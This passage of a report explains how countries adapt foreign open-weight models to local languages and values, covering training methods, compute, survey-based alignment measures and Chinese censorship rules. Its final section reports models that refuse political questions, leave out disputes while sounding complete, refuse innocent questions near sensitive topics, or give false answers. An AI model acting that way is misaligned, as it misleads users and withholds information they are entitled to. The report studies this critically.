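Here p is the probability that the model gives each token of the new text. Training therefore makes a word used in a Malay newspaper more likely wherever the source model gave it too low a probability. This mostly changes the model's knowledge, such as vocabulary, grammar, names and local facts. It affects judgement only indirectly, because the model becomes more likely to produce opinions that are common in the new text.

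The third generation of SEA-LION has the most fully documented training process. AI Singapore started from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. According to *SEA-LION*, the engineers filtered web pages by language, cleaned them and compared mixtures in trials of 10 billion tokens each. They then trained on 200 billion tokens, of which 55% were Southeast Asian languages, 25% English and 20% computer code. The English and code guard against catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites older abilities. On SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own test of Southeast Asian languages, continued pretraining raised the average score by about 6 points for the Llama version and 7 for the Gemma version. It also weakened the Llama version's ability to follow instructions, which later stages had to restore.

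More training text does not help every language equally. AI Singapore used about 500 billion tokens in 11 languages for the Gemma version of its fourth-generation model, according to *OpenSeal* (2026), an outside project on Southeast Asian models. Google DeepMind reports that Gemma 3 had probably already been trained on the good public text in languages such as Indonesian, so new material helped more than repeating the old. AI Singapore gave research papers more weight than casual forum posts. It removed low-quality and toxic passages using simple rules and another language model, so value judgements about what counts as toxic depended largely on that model's output. Native speakers checked small early batches.

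The source model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can also limit what continued pretraining achieves. In September 2026 AI Singapore added Nvidia as its third large supplier when it released models built on Nemotron 3. The technical report, *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), found that Nvidia's tokenizer needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. A billion tokens of Tamil therefore contain about a fifth as much text, so the model can learn less Tamil from the same amount of training. A long document also takes up about five times as much of its context window. AI Singapore kept the tokenizer, which Nvidia designed mainly for other languages, because replacing it would have meant altering the parts of the network that take in and put out tokens.

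The computing for a finished run is surprisingly cheap. The table multiplies the number of chips by the hours they ran.

| SEA-LION version | Regional and other tokens | Continued pretraining, GPU-hours | Post-training, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| v3, Llama, 8 billion parameters | 200 billion | about 9,200 | about 1,000 |
| v3, Gemma, 9 billion | 200 billion | about 15,400 | about 1,350 |
| v4.8, Nemotron, 30 billion | 150 billion | about 3,700 | about 900 |
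| v4.8, Nemotron, 120 billion | 33.5 billion | about 6,000 | about 2,700 |

At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the most expensive row comes to about $50,000, a tiny fraction of the budget for Singapore's programme. Adapters with more money can do much more training. Liu (2026), in *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*, reports that the Saudi company Humain trained a 428-billion-parameter Chinese model, MiniMax-M3, on more than a trillion additional tokens of Arabic. That figure comes from Humain and is at least five times the amount used for SEA-LION's third generation.

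The two Nemotron versions also suggest that the choice of source model matters more than the volume of regional text. The smaller model activates 3 billion of its parameters for each token, and the larger activates 12 billion. By the usual estimate of 6 operations per active parameter per token, their continued pretraining used nearly the same amount of computation, about 2.7 × 10²¹ operations for the smaller model and 2.4 × 10²¹ for the larger. After post-training, the smaller model had gained about 5 points on SEA-HELM and the larger 14. The larger model also had a longer post-training run, so size may not explain all of the difference.

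### Example answers and preferences

Training on example answers, also called supervised fine-tuning, normally uses the next-word loss on the answer alone:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question and y is the example answer, so the model learns to produce answers like y but not questions like x. The method strongly affects style, such as the length, politeness and language of the reply, and also shapes judgement on questions that resemble the examples. It adds less knowledge than continued pretraining because the examples contain far less text.

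The values a model learns then depend on who writes the answers. For the third generation of SEA-LION, AI Singapore used about 16.8 million pairs of instructions and answers. The first 9.5 million were mainly in English and covered reasoning, mathematics and code. Of the remaining 7.3 million, Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 generated 5 million in Southeast Asian languages, and the rest were in English. The engineers used Magpie, a method in which a model writes the user's question as well as the answer. *SEA-LION* also mentions examples that native Southeast Asians wrote by hand, but this breakdown suggests they were a small share. The opinions and manners in the regional-language answers therefore came largely from an American and a Chinese model.

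That is a sensible way to teach fluency, because good example answers in Burmese or Tamil are scarce and paying people to write five million of them would cost far more than the chips. For the later Gemma version, Google DeepMind describes using AI agents to turn regional documents into conversations, which at least ties the subject matter to local sources. But neither process includes finding out what a Malaysian or a Singaporean would want the answer to be.

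The test scores are another reason to treat this as general training. The first set of examples was mostly in English, but it raised the SEA-HELM average by about 7.5 to 8 points, not much less than the 9 to 10 points the second set added. Training a model to follow instructions in English also makes it better at following them in Thai.

Some versions are made with little more than example answers. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-8B-VL* describes a small text-and-image model that the team built from a Qwen model, using about 9 million pairs of prompts and example answers and some model merging. The new model kept Qwen's ability to interpret images even though the examples were mainly text.

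Preference training addresses judgement more directly, because it shows the model two answers to the same question and marks one as better. The third-generation SEA-LION models used SimPO, a method that Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen published in 2024. For a question x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

L = −log σ( (β / |y⁺|) log p(y⁺ | x) − (β / |y⁻|) log p(y⁻ | x) − γ )

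The loss divides each answer's log-probability by its length in tokens, |y|, so that long answers are not penalized for their length. The constant β scales the difference between the two averages, and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer should score higher. The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If β is 2, γ is 1, and the average log-probability per token is −0.9 for the preferred answer and −1.1 for the rejected one, the expression in brackets is 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6, and the loss is about 1.04. If training moves the averages to −0.7 and −1.7, the expression becomes 1 and the loss falls to about 0.31.

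The formula doesn't depend on why one answer was better, so a ministry, a panel of clerics or a representative sample of citizens could supply the pairs without changing the arithmetic. This makes preference training the obvious place to put national values, but it can also serve quite different ends. Google DeepMind reports that, for the Gemma-based fourth generation, the team took a strong answer from an existing conversation and had it rewritten to be worse. Such pairs teach a model to prefer competent answers to poor ones, but not which of two competent answers a Muslim family in Kelantan or a secular family in Singapore would prefer.

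Preference training has side effects too. In the third-generation Llama version, it raised the score for Indonesian conversation from about 56 to 68 but lowered the SEA-HELM average from 58 to 51. *SEA-LION* reports that it encouraged longer and more sensitive answers but weakened performance on narrower tasks and some instruction-following. AI Singapore accepted that loss temporarily and then regained the lost performance by merging models.

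### Distillation and merging

Training on example answers gives a model one correct token at each position. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to many possible tokens. These probabilities carry more information, including how likely the teacher was to choose a different token.

AI Singapore reversed the usual order in its Nemotron versions. The student model first generates an answer, and the teacher, a 550-billion-parameter Nemotron model, then assigns its own probabilities at each point in that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, which corrects mistakes the student actually makes, and the improved student generates the next answers. The training used more than 100,000 sessions, with up to about 3,000 running at once, and took 12 hours for the smaller model and 24 for the larger.

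Distillation can change a model's knowledge, style and judgement together, but always towards the teacher model's. Whoever adapts the model influences the result by choosing the teacher and the practice questions. If Singapore supplies questions about local customs and Nvidia's model grades the answers, that model largely determines what counts as a good answer.

Merging requires no training at all. In its simplest form it averages the weights of several models:

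θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λₙθₙ, where the λs add up to 1

Each θ stands for all the weights of one model, and λ for that model's share in the merge. If a weight is 0.20 in the source model and 0.30 in the adapted one, an equal merge sets it to 0.25. This works only when the models have the same architecture. In practice they should also descend from the same source, since otherwise the weight in a given position may serve a different function in each. The methods that AI Singapore used extend this averaging. They typically start from a base model, calculate how the weights of each other model differ from it, and add a weighted combination of those differences to the base. Sometimes they first discard some of the differences or resolve cases where models changed the same weight in opposite directions.

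AI Singapore merges models mainly to undo forgetting. In the final step for the third-generation Llama version, it used Meta's original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the base and merged in its own models from before and after preference training. The model's average SEA-HELM score rose from about 51 to 62, higher than at any earlier stage. The team chose which models to merge by trial and error, which is normal because nobody can yet reliably predict which merges will work.

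Merging with the source developer's own assistant has a drawback for anyone who wants different values, because it brings back some of that developer's post-training, including some of the original tone and political caution. AI Singapore did the same with the Nemotron models, merging each with one that Nvidia had post-trained. A low learning rate and a large share of English text also help to preserve the source model. All of these techniques keep useful abilities intact, but they can't separate those abilities from the source model's attitudes.

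### Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 as a worked example

The Qwen version from late 2025 combined several of these stages. Alibaba had already pretrained Qwen on 36 trillion tokens covering 119 languages and dialects. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* (2025) lists about 100 billion tokens of continued pretraining in seven languages, followed by fine-tuning on about 8 million question-and-answer pairs. AI Singapore's catalogue labels the model only as supervised fine-tuning, which leaves out the continued pretraining.

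Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, about two to compute the prediction and four to work out how each weight should change. At that rate, AI Singapore's continued pretraining took about 1.9 × 10²² operations, or 0.28% of the 6.9 × 10²⁴ used in Alibaba's pretraining. Training on the question-and-answer pairs took about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.01% of Alibaba's total, assuming 500 tokens per pair.

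The estimate assumes that both organisations trained all the parameters on every token, and that Alibaba used the full 36 trillion tokens for this size of model. It leaves out the extra computing that long texts require, Alibaba's post-training, AI Singapore's trial runs and any computing used to produce the example answers. Since the number of parameters is the same throughout, the percentages are ratios of tokens, and a moderate error in the rule of thumb would not change them.

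A share of 0.28% can still be large for a single language. Alibaba's announcement does not break down its 36 trillion tokens by language, but if Burmese made up 0.01% of them, Qwen would have been trained on 3.6 billion Burmese tokens. An equal seventh of AI Singapore's text would add about 14 billion, four times as much, and no later pretraining could overwrite it because it would come last. This could plausibly improve the model's grammar, make its phrasing more idiomatic and teach it more local facts. The example answers, at 0.01%, can also matter because they directly train how the assistant responds.

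The same training is unlikely to change what the model learned about subjects that the regional text rarely covers. Most of its knowledge of world history, medicine or foreign politics still comes from the text that Alibaba chose. AI Singapore was not trying to replace that knowledge. It picked Qwen partly for its reasoning ability, which it wanted to keep. A value has almost no chance of affecting the model's replies unless it appears in the Southeast Asian text or the example answers, and even one that appears there often may have no effect.

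Version 4.5 relies even more heavily on Alibaba. The model card for AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* states that the post-training "consists solely of distillation and model merging", and it lists no continued pretraining. The teacher was Alibaba's larger Qwen3.5, so the student learned about the region mostly through a Chinese model. That is a reasonable engineering choice if Qwen3.5 already handles these languages well, but version 4 offered more points in training where a government could add its own values.

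### Better language without better cultural judgement

The Nemotron results show that a model can improve in a language while its cultural score falls. The smaller model scored 75 for understanding Tamil, up from 19 for the Nvidia model it started from, but its Tamil score on the cultural part of the test fell from 10 to 3. In Thai it scored 49 on culture, slightly below the source model and well below the 66 of the newer Nvidia model that AI Singapore merged into it. The larger model's cultural score rose in all seven languages, so the problem is not inherent in the method. Because the overall average rose for both models, a government that looked only at that figure would have missed the smaller model's cultural declines.

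A good cultural score mostly measures knowledge. The main cultural task in the updated SEA-HELM tests a model on how particular things in a culture relate to each other. A model can correctly list the foods forbidden at a religious festival and still give advice that no observant person would accept. The suite also includes KALAHI, for Filipino only, a set of everyday situations that the developers designed with native speakers from the Philippines. In the newest version, the model writes its own response instead of choosing from a list, and another model grades it against criteria specific to each question.

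KALAHI comes closer to testing values. The larger model's cultural score in Filipino, which includes KALAHI, rose from 53 to 72, although AI Singapore used no dedicated Filipino text in continued pretraining. The gain may have come from related languages, the teacher model, or the Filipino example answers used in post-training. This fits the idea that post-training does more than bulk text to shape a model's judgments about what is appropriate, but a single score can't separate the possible causes. Checking whether such answers match what people in a country think requires comparing them with surveys.

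### Values from religious scholars and from law

Adapting a model to values requires someone to decide the right answers to contested questions. NurAI gives that role to Islamic scholars and clerics. A supervisory board of them from Malaysia, Indonesia, Brunei and elsewhere shaped the model, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Zetrix unveils AI chatbot for Muslims with DeepSeek’s knowhow* (2025). The values thus come from a religious authority that a company assembled, rather than from a survey of Malaysian Muslims or, at the outset, from the state. At the launch, TechNode Global reported that a framework with Malaysia's religious affairs department, JAKIM, and bodies in Indonesia and Egypt was still to come. Zetrix's *Malaysia Builds the World’s First Shariah-Aligned AI* also places such frameworks "in the future".

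Zetrix describes features more than training stages, but several features correspond to methods already discussed. Users can open linked documents such as fatwas (formal opinions of Islamic jurists), which suggests that the system searches an approved collection. They can also talk to "avatars" of individual scholars, which Zetrix trained on datasets the scholars supplied. The avatars could use example answers, search or both. Zetrix was also collecting scans of old manuscripts as training data. NurAI is supposed to send people to a qualified scholar for formal rulings, which is sensible given how poorly general models did on *IslamicLegalBench*.

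It is less clear how much of NurAI comes from China. Salaam Gateway's *Malaysia’s Zetrix AI launches first Shariah-aligned large language model* describes it as built on DeepSeek's open model. Free Malaysia Today reports that Zetrix followed methods DeepSeek had popularised, worked with the Chinese company on an architecture of its own, and had help from about 10 DeepSeek researchers. The scholars were adding Islamic guidance to an existing Chinese model if Zetrix started from DeepSeek's weights, but shaping a new one if it borrowed only the network design, which contains no opinions.

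The board also has to decide how to handle disagreements between schools of Islamic law. A model "aligned with Shariah" must follow one school, present several or leave the choice to the user, and each option would require different example answers and preference pairs. Two boards of equally learned scholars could therefore produce noticeably different models.

National law is a more clearly defined source, since statutes are published and courts settle disputes about what they mean. The Indian legal technology group OpenNyAI drew on it for Aalap, an assistant released in 2024. The developers trained the French open-weight model Mistral 7B on example answers to Indian legal tasks, aiming to teach legal reasoning more than recall of particular laws. An operator can instead supply statutes and judgments through search, and update them when Parliament amends an act. However, law covers only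 part of what people mean by values. For example, it doesn't determine how to speak to an elderly relative.

To adapt a model to local languages, engineers need examples of how people actually talk. Sarvam post-trained its Mistral-based Sarvam-M to handle Indian languages in Latin letters as well as in their own scripts, because many Indians type them in Latin letters. Users can easily tell whether this adaptation works. The company also says that the model's character reflects "Indian cultural values", which is much harder to check because India has many religions, castes and regional traditions, and the phrase doesn't specify whose values it means.

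## Whose values these are and how closely models match them

Sarvam's phrase "Indian cultural values" could mean what Indian law requires, what religious leaders teach or what most Indians tell pollsters. These often overlap. In all four countries, for example, the law, the clergy and the public condemn theft and expect children to respect their parents. They differ on the subjects where a government is most likely to want its own model.

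### Three meanings of national values

A developer who takes values from the state can find them in statutes, court rulings and official doctrine. Indonesia's official doctrine, Pancasila, has five principles, including belief in one God and national unity. *IndoSafety* (2025), a safety test for models in Indonesian languages, has a checklist question on whether an answer deviates from Pancasila's values.

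A developer can defer to a recognised authority by consulting scholars or clergy, as Zetrix did for NurAI. But in Malaysia, state and religious authority overlap. Islamonweb's *Malaysia Launches First Shariah-Aligned AI Language Model* lists JAKIM, a government department, among NurAI's religious collaborators. It also reports that the deputy prime minister officiated at the launch.

A developer who wants a model to match the public's values needs representative surveys. The usual source is the World Values Survey, whose latest wave covers 66 countries and regions with more than 1,000 respondents in each, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025).

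In Malaysia the sharpest conflicts concern race, religion and royalty, known as the "3R" issues. The constitution protects the special position of the Malays and the natives of Sabah and Sarawak, together known as Bumiputera. The Sedition Act makes it a crime to question that position or to bring a royal ruler into contempt. But the public is split over Bumiputera privileges. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee et al., 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians by the Merdeka Center, a polling organisation, in which 49% supported the privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Among Malays, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia wanted equal treatment. A model that follows the law would refuse to write a speech calling for an end to the privileges, whereas one that follows the survey would treat the speech as an ordinary political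 opinion. Islamic officials can give Muslims a definite answer on religion, but about a third of Malaysians are not Muslim.

In India the law is sometimes more liberal than public opinion. The constitution abolished untouchability and bans caste discrimination, and couples from different castes may legally marry. Yet in a Pew Research Center survey published in 2021, 64% of Indians said it was very important to stop women in their community from marrying outside their caste. A woman who asked an assistant about such a marriage might get support from a model based on the constitution and a warning from one based on the survey. No religious body could settle the matter, since Hinduism has no central authority and its teachers disagree about caste. The law is more restrictive about religious speech. It punishes deliberate insults to a community's beliefs, which gives a cautious developer a reason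 to keep its model from criticizing religion at all.

The UAE's law departs from religious teaching on some points and enforces it on others. Since 2020 it has allowed unmarried couples to live together, which Islamic teaching forbids, but same-sex relations remain a crime. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) presents a dataset of preferred answers for different Arab countries, in which alcohol is acceptable in certain venues in the UAE but strictly forbidden in Saudi Arabia and Libya. A 2021 UAE cybercrime law punishes online content that mocks the state or damages its reputation.

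The UAE public's views on these questions are hard to measure. The latest World Values Survey does not cover the country, and when *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compared models with that survey, its Arabic data came from Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. A pollster would also have to decide whether to include the foreigners who make up nearly nine-tenths of residents. Few people would criticise a ruler to a stranger if an insult could bring a prison sentence.

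### The dispute over local norms

Advocates of national models argue that a foreign model already has values, so leaving it unchanged is also a choice. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Pew's international surveys. Pew asked people whether military rule would be a good way to govern their country, and 53% of Indians answered "very good" or "somewhat good", compared with 17% of Americans. Llama 3.1 8B put 99% of its probability on "very bad", an answer only 63% of Americans chose. The model therefore doesn't match American opinion either, and its training seems to have turned a majority view into a near-certainty.

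The same example shows why matching the public isn't always desirable. About half of Indians looked favourably on military rule, but few people who want a more Indian model want it to advocate military rule. A model can report that view without endorsing it, and much of the case for local norms requires only that the model know what people think.

The main objection is that a government can use these methods to narrow what its citizens read. Preference training can teach a model to avoid criticizing a ministry in the same way that it teaches a model to avoid being rude. This censorship can also be harder to notice than older forms. Readers may know that a government has banned a book, and they can see when a chatbot refuses to answer, but a model that has learned to leave out a dispute gives a fluent answer that seems complete. Some Chinese models already do this on political subjects, and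 models derived from them can inherit the same omissions.

Defenders can reply that publishers and foreign AI companies must obey local speech laws anyway, so a national model adds no new restriction. This argument is good as long as people can use other models, but weak if a government puts a single model into schools and public offices and blocks the rest. A model can also obey a speech law without hiding what the law restricts. A Malaysian model could decline to write an attack on Bumiputera privileges and still explain what the privileges are, what the Sedition Act forbids and how young Malaysians divide on the question. A developer who leaves out this information is probably doing more than the law requires.

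Taking values from surveys instead of a ministry reduces the state's influence but leaves minorities exposed to the majority's opinion of them. Using a foreign model doesn't reliably protect them either. In *Mind the Gap*, Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini pairs of favourable and unfavourable scenarios about Indian religious groups and asked which was more plausible. It tended to pick the unfavourable ones for Shia and Sunni Muslims, Jains and Parsis, and the favourable ones for Hindus and Sikhs.

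A model that presents several views could ease some of the worries on both sides. Agarwal and colleagues describe three designs, taken from earlier work by Taylor Sorensen and others. An "Overton" model sets out the range of reasonable views in every answer. A steerable model adopts whichever view its user asks for. A distributional model varies its answers in proportion to public support, so if 100 young Malaysians asked it about Bumiputera privileges, about half would get an argument in favour and half an argument against. The Overton design seems best for public information, because every user learns that people disagree. But someone still has to decide which views are reasonable, and Malaysian law may forbid the model from arguing for one of them.

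Ordinary preference training makes all three designs harder, because it rewards a single winning answer. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence, for which either 1957 or 1963 can be a fair answer. Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. To find out how common such cases are, they took topics from Malaysian forums and social media and used American and Chinese models to write three answers to each of 107 prompts. They recruited 20 Malaysians from several ethnic groups, and three of them judged whether each answer was acceptable. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority of their judges.

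That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judges accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The experiment shows that training on a single winning answer discards others that most judges would accept, but not that the judges' disagreements followed ethnic, religious or regional lines.

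### How researchers measure a match

Researchers compare a model with a country's public by giving the model survey questions with the original answer options. For each question, they record the probability the model assigns to each option, or ask many times and count the answers. They then measure the gap between the model's distribution of answers and the survey respondents' distribution, which is weighted to represent the population, and average the gap over many questions.

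Suppose a survey asks whether divorce is acceptable. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Always | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Country B | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Model | 50% | 40% | 10% |

To support their main measures, Shankar and colleagues also report a score based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how many steps, to turn one distribution into the other. To turn the model's answers into country A's, 0.3 has to move from "always" to "sometimes", and then 0.4 from "sometimes" to "never", for a total of 0.7. With N ordered options, the score is

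R = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the distance. The model scores 1 − 0.7/2 = 0.65 against country A. Against country B, only 0.1 has to move one step, so the score is 0.95. The model is much closer to B.

Agarwal and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options. A version of it is also one of Shankar and colleagues' two main measures. For distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

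D = √( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) )

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In the example it is about 0.40 between the model and country A and 0.09 between the model and country B. Subtracting each from 1 gives similarities of 0.60 and 0.91. Agarwal and colleagues then subtract one country's similarity from the other's to get a lean, which here is about 0.31 towards B.

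A high score may still mean very little. A model that gave each of the three options on divorce a probability of one-third would favor none of them, yet its Wasserstein score against country A would be 0.85, well above the 0.65 of the model in the table.

Models' answers are also unstable. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites evidence that their multiple-choice answers can differ from what they write freely and can change with small variations in the prompt. Some researchers use the prompt's language as a stand-in for a country, which is another problem. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared 16 languages on 14 political topics and found that the language affected the answers, but that no language consistently leaned one way across topics.

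### What the comparisons found

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether models that are better at a language also come closer to the values of its speakers. They told each model, in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese, to imagine surveying a group of random people and write down the replies, rather than give its own opinion. They collected 300 responses for each combination of model and language and used another model to label each imagined reply as for or against. Then they correlated the shares in favour with results from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

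Google's Gemma models came closer to local opinion as their language ability improved, in all four languages. OpenAI's models did so only in English, and in Dutch they moved further away. The best correlations were only about 0.4. A model's consistency across differently worded prompts predicted its match with public opinion better than its language ability did. Language ability may therefore help a model match local opinion, but it does not ensure a match. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the languages was Asian. However, *MSQA* (2026), which tested 21 leading models on cultural facts in 11 language groups, also found that fluency can hide weak cultural knowledge.

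Shankar and colleagues used Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories, including India, Malaysia and Singapore. GPT-4o-mini scored 95.2% on questions that did not mention religion and 90.2% on those that did, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar drop. They conclude that models represent public opinion well except on religion. The evidence for that exception is mixed because GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse on demographic questions than on religious ones, and its Jensen–Shannon result was almost the same with and without religion. Scores around 90% also don't necessarily mean a close match, as the invented example shows. Asking in the local language reduced the gap. For Gemma 3 in Sri Lanka, the divergence fell from 0.47 in English to 0.32 in Sinhala.

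None of those were national models. Agarwal and colleagues tested six Indian models, including Sarvam-M, Airavata and Krutrim-2, against six global ones. They chose 94 of Pew's questions on which Indian and American opinion clearly differed. When the questions were in English and didn't mention India, none of the Indian models leaned significantly towards Indian opinion, and three leaned towards American opinion. After adjusting for how far apart the two publics were on each question, Sarvam-M leaned 22% of the possible distance towards the United States, more than the French model it was built on. Asking in Hindi made two of the Indian models lean towards India, but only by 7% and 4%.

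The size of these leans should be read with some caution. Sarvam-M put 98% of its probability on "very bad" for military rule, almost the same as Llama. Answers that concentrated are far from any public's, so the measure partly reflects which country's most common answer the model happened to pick. But other tests in the study point the same way. On 29 questions about Indian etiquette, Sarvam-M answered 35% correctly, compared with 61% for its source model. For example, Sarvam-M judged it acceptable to pass the salt with only the left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Agarwal and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, because most of the Indian models learned from example answers translated from English or from very little local text.

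They also had 115 Indians write short essays, most of them with suggestions from either Sarvam-M or GPT-4o. When the subject was a favourite food or public figure, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. When one participant wrote about Indian Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue. A system prompt stating that the user was Indian made all the first suggestions Indian, but the descriptions stayed generic, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story". An instruction can evidently correct a model's choice of subject more easily than how it writes about that subject.

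Most of these Indian models were small adaptations of foreign ones. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) included larger and newer models in *XL-SafetyBench*, several of them trained from scratch by their makers. Among them were Sarvam 105B and Param2 from India, and Falcon-H1, Jais 2 and K2 Think V2 from the UAE. For each of ten countries, the test has 100 everyday requests that contain a detail likely to offend local custom or break local law. In France, for instance, chrysanthemums are a poor thank-you gift because they signify death. The score is the share of relevant answers in which the model points out the problem.

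Most of the 27 national models scored below 15%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81% on the UAE's requests and 63% on India's, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 49% and 41%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which is American like Gemini, scored only 3% and 4%, so a model's country of origin explains little. General capability and post-training probably matter more. This is awkward for governments because a foreign commercial model may detect a local taboo that the national model misses.

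However, the test measures whether a model detects a norm, not whether the model's values match it. A quarter of the requests involve legal risks, such as blasphemy laws or limits on online speech, and the rest involve customs. A single score therefore combines the state's norms with the public's.

Further training can improve cultural behaviour, but perhaps less in the local language. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* reports that preference training on an existing dataset raised Llama 3.1 8B's score for cultural appropriateness, as judged by another model, from 3.23 to 3.85 out of 5 in English, but only from 3.13 to 3.24 in Arabic.

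### What MalayMMLU and SEA-HELM measure

The scores that builders usually cite don't compare a model with public opinion. *MalayMMLU* (Poh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name that tests knowledge in Malay. It has more than 24,000 questions from 22 subjects in the Malaysian school curriculum, according to YTL Power International's *YTL AI Labs Releases the First MalayMMLU*. YTL AI Labs, the maker of ILMU, developed it with Universiti Malaya. A high score shows that a model can answer questions in Malay about what Malaysian schools teach. In a subject such as history, that may include the state's version of events, but a model that gives the expected answer in an exam can still give different advice in conversation.

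Multiple-choice tests can overstate even how much models know about a culture. *MyCulture* (2025) has 2,600 questions in Malay about Malaysia's cultures, some without ready-made answer options. That format lowered models' accuracy by more than 17%.

SEA-HELM is broader: in the version AI Singapore used in September 2026, culture is one of eight categories, which also include reasoning, instruction-following and safety. *SEA-LION-v4.8* reports that adaptation raised the larger model's cultural score in Malay from 41 to 55, a substantial gain, but mostly in cultural knowledge. IMDA describes SEA-LION's answers as more accurate and better suited to local contexts than those of global models, and refers readers to SEA-HELM's results. Those results can support a claim about language and some cultural knowledge, but not one about values.

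Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues (2025) did not use opinion surveys in *SEA-HELM* because, they argue, outsiders often choose the questions, which may miss a community's own concerns and reveal little about how people act in daily life. The first version's only cultural test was KALAHI, the set of 150 prompts about everyday Filipino situations. In *KALAHI*, Montalan, Ngui and colleagues (2024) found that the best model answered 46% correctly, compared with 89% for native Filipinos. The test scores models on whether they choose what an average Filipino would say or do. This works for greeting an elder, where most people agree, but not for a question like Bumiputera privileges, where the public splits almost evenly and there is no average answer to score against.

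The UAE's developers also rely mainly on tests of knowledge and language. *Jais 2* (2026) reports that its 70-billion-parameter model had the highest average score on four Arabic culture tests, which cover facts, common sense, dialects and appropriate wording.

*Benchmarking Multi-National Value Alignment for Large Language Models* (Shi, Ju and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for national values, but it covers only China, the United States, Britain, France and Germany. In Malaysia, the AI safety adviser Chan Tzu Kit praised ILMU and NurAI in The Sun Malaysia's *Homegrown ILMU, NurAI position Malaysia to lead Asean in trustworthy, values-based AI*, but asked for independent tests of how often they refuse and how accurate they are on religion, health and finance. Such tests would be useful, but they would not show whether the models' judgements match those of the state, the clergy or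 the public.

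## Political content that remains from the original developer

A Malaysian assistant built on a Chinese model may explain Malay wedding customs well and then describe Taiwan as China's foreign ministry does. Inherited political content means the refusals, omissions and official positions that a derivative model keeps from its source model. Builders can easily overlook it because tests such as MalayMMLU and SEA-HELM cover the adapting country or region, not the politics of the country that supplied the weights.

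### How Chinese rules shape a model

A developer can shape a model's political answers by leaving texts out of pretraining, rewarding some answers over others in post-training, or putting filters around the service. Someone who downloads the weights gets the effects of both training stages but not the filters.

Chinese law pushes developers to use all these methods. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, cover any such service offered to the public in mainland China, including by foreign companies. Article 4 requires services to uphold "socialist core values" and bans, among other things, content that damages the national image or undermines national unity. Before release, companies must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator,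 according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026). The regulator also checks companies after release. During a 2025 campaign, it reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources".

On 29 February 2024, a national standards committee turned the Measures' principles into numerical requirements in the Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, was among the 35 institutions that drafted the requirements. Ito and Takaguchi (2025) explain in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* that a developer must reject a source of training text if more than 5% of it is "illegal or harmful". Developers also may not train on material that China blocks, such as Wikipedia. The finished model must then pass three tests.

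| Test | Minimum size of question set | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General answers | 2,000 | over 1,000 | at least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | at least 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | at least 300 | at most 5% refused |

A model would fail the test if it refused every question or none, so developers have to teach it, or a filter around it, to recognise which political questions to refuse. But *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, notes that companies probably write the harmless test questions themselves, so a model could pass while still refusing innocent questions close to a sensitive subject. A successor standard has applied since November 2025, by which time 611 services had registered.

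In principle, a company could meet these rules by filtering the model's answers, and still publish weights free of political training. DeepSeek's official app has filters that interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive subjects, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). But *R1dacted* (2025) found censorship in copies of DeepSeek-R1 that ran locally, without the company's filters, so at least some of the censorship is in the weights.

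Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, each in 100 separate conversations. The subjects included protests, dissidents and Wikipedia pages that China had once blocked individually. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

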